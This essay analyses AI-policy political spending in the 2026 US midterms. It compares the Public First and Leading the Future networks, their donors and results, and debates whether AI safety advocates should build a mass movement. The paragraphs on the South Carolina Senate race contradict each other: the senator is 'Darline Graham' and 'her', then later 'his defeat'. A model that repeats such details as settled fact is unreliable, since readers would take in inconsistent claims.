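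Despite the restriction, a gift that pays for no election advertisements can roughly double the amount that other donors' money can buy. A nonprofit of this kind must usually keep political activity below half of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education and receives $30 million from other donors, it can pass the whole $30 million to its super PACs, because that is only 43% of the $70 million it spends. Without Anthropic's money, it would have to keep more than half of the $30 million out of politics.

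Education is also hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like" Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because the advertisements did not tell anyone how to vote, they did not necessarily count as political.

By the spring of 2026 the nonprofit had moved at least $5.5 million into its super PACs that could not have come from Anthropic, and it would not name the donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called this ironic because the group's website lists accountability and transparency as its first issue. The other known donors include Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Dario Amodei later gave $1 million of his own money. Leading the Future disclosed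 the donors to its super PACs, though it also funds a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors.

Outsiders can't check whether a group is independent when its donors are undisclosed, a problem the Sierra Club's members faced with its money from the gas industry. If most of the $5.5 million came from Anthropic's shareholders, politicians would have reason to treat Public First as the company's ally. If it came from people with no stake in any AI company, publishing their names would help the group.

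### The November results

The two networks fought hardest in June, over a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, a candidate who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. By defeating him, it could show other politicians that opposing it might lose them an election, much as the Anti-Saloon League had done with Governor Herrick.

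| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |
| The Bores primary | About $15 million for him | About $8 million against him |
| Best-known donors | Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman |

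Most of these figures come from a post-election tally in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A tracker run by the writer Molly White shows a lower total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The networks may be counting spending that the tracker leaves out.

Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters had hardly rejected the cause. The attack also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give the group a second $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political operation.

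Leading the Future's 41 wins are weak evidence of its power, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a week before the vote that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. One exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

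Winning candidates also do not always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported the state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But a group that wants to stop laws needs less from politicians than a group that wants to pass them, and a few senators willing to listen to it may be enough.

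Public First took more risks and can point to more specific gains. Wiener won a House seat after the network gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, and so did Manny Rutinel, who had championed Colorado's AI law. Both would probably have favoured regulation without any help, so the network's money affected their chances of winning more than their views. The network did less well with Republicans, and several it backed lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

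### Whether to build a mass movement

Until recently, most AI safety advocates did not try to recruit the public, and their protests are still small. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race.

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks AI safety groups should stay small. A popular movement needs a demand that its members can remember and hold on to for years, as the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union had. The right demands on AI keep changing with the technology, and a movement that had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would now be asking for something impossible. Members would also struggle to tell whether they were winning, because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners, by contrast,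 can count deaths and use the count to decide when to switch from seat belts to speed limits.

He expects such a movement to drift towards causes with more obvious appeal, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies. Its own recruits would then have captured it. He also fears that organising the public would weaken the support that already exists. Senators voted 99 to 1 for state AI laws because they believed that ordinary people, unprompted, wanted them. A politician cares about 5,000 campaigners mainly as a sign of what many more voters think, and campaigners recruited by a foundation are a much weaker sign of that.

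Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues the opposite. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the group Humans First, argues that the safety groups will never match the industry's money or connections, so they need allies with power of their own, such as customers who can stop buying, workers who can strike, and voters. McCoy thinks these people will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and that Congress will write its AI laws for whichever organised groups show up.

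The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* also reports that the public ranks human extinction last among its worries about AI. McCoy's side can argue from this that extinction will reach the agenda only alongside other issues, while Leicht can argue that those issues will push it off.

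The events of 2026 support McCoy's view more than Leicht's. Anger about data centres and jobs helped elect a Congress in which Trahan could make her bill stricter on the dangers that safety groups care about most. The demands have also changed less than Leicht expected. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold SB 1047 used in 2024. But the new Congress has not passed anything yet, and its members could easily decide that their voters wanted only a law on data centres.

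Leicht's warning about radicals has more support. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when people can tell the two apart, and few people can tell one AI safety group from another. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group that condemned the attack. An OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". By November the attack had done no great visible harm to the cause, though a worse one might have.

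Leicht proposes narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency. He offers Encode as a model because it made progress by combining its reputation as a youth group with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. He and McCoy both want safety groups to draw support from people with other concerns, and they disagree mainly about whether to put everyone in one movement.

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, places people in governments and companies, and prefers to hire and fund people who share its concerns. Outsiders cannot see its motives, so they judge it by the results and push back. Ngo thought this had already happened in the arguments over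 billionaire philanthropy and whether companies should release their models openly.

Ngo recommended that the community put more effort into legitimacy, including by informing the public, and stop thinking that it's responsible for making sure everything goes well. Leicht worries that public campaigning will look manufactured, while Ngo thinks it looks less like a grab for power than private lobbying does. Both could be right, depending on who funds the campaigning and whether they disclose it. Public First's millions in anonymous funding are the sort of thing Ngo was warning about.

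A later comment on Ngo's post argues that his advice is irrelevant because any issue American voters care about will divide the parties, whatever its advocates do. Environmentalism is a precedent, but it took decades to divide the parties deeply, and AI safety groups may need only a few years of cooperation between the parties to pass a law.

### Whether voters would switch sides

AI is unpopular. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. On the same day, by Stan's count, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

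The ballot measures are better evidence than exit polls of what people will do, since people could vote for one without abandoning their party. An exit poll cannot show whether an issue changed anyone's vote. Suppose 560 of 1,000 voters call AI a major factor, but 540 of them would have chosen the same party anyway. AI then changed only 20 votes, enough to decide a very close race but not a safe seat.

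Democrats also won in Texas and Ohio the night Graham lost, and much of the swing had nothing to do with AI, so his defeat does not prove that Republican voters will switch over AI. Voters who did act on AI seem to have been thinking more about electricity bills and jobs than about models escaping control. The Bores primary did not test whether people would vote on AI safety itself, because his main rival supported it too.

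The AI safety movement still has supporters in both parties. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus with Democratic and Republican chairs, and The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes an advocate who was pleased to have both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders on the same side. But this support does not give the movement an exit threat, because few Democratic leaders can believe at present that voters who care about AI safety might switch to the Republicans, whose president dismisses people who want to slow AI down as "negative forces". Democratic leaders have more to fear from primary challenges than from such defections.

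Republican leaders have more reason to worry about losing such voters, and safety groups need some Republican votes in Congress. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 that most bills require, and Trump can veto any that pass. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs Public First with a former Republican one, expects AI safety to be a test for candidates of both parties in 2028. Republican senators up for re-election that year will have to judge how likely that is.
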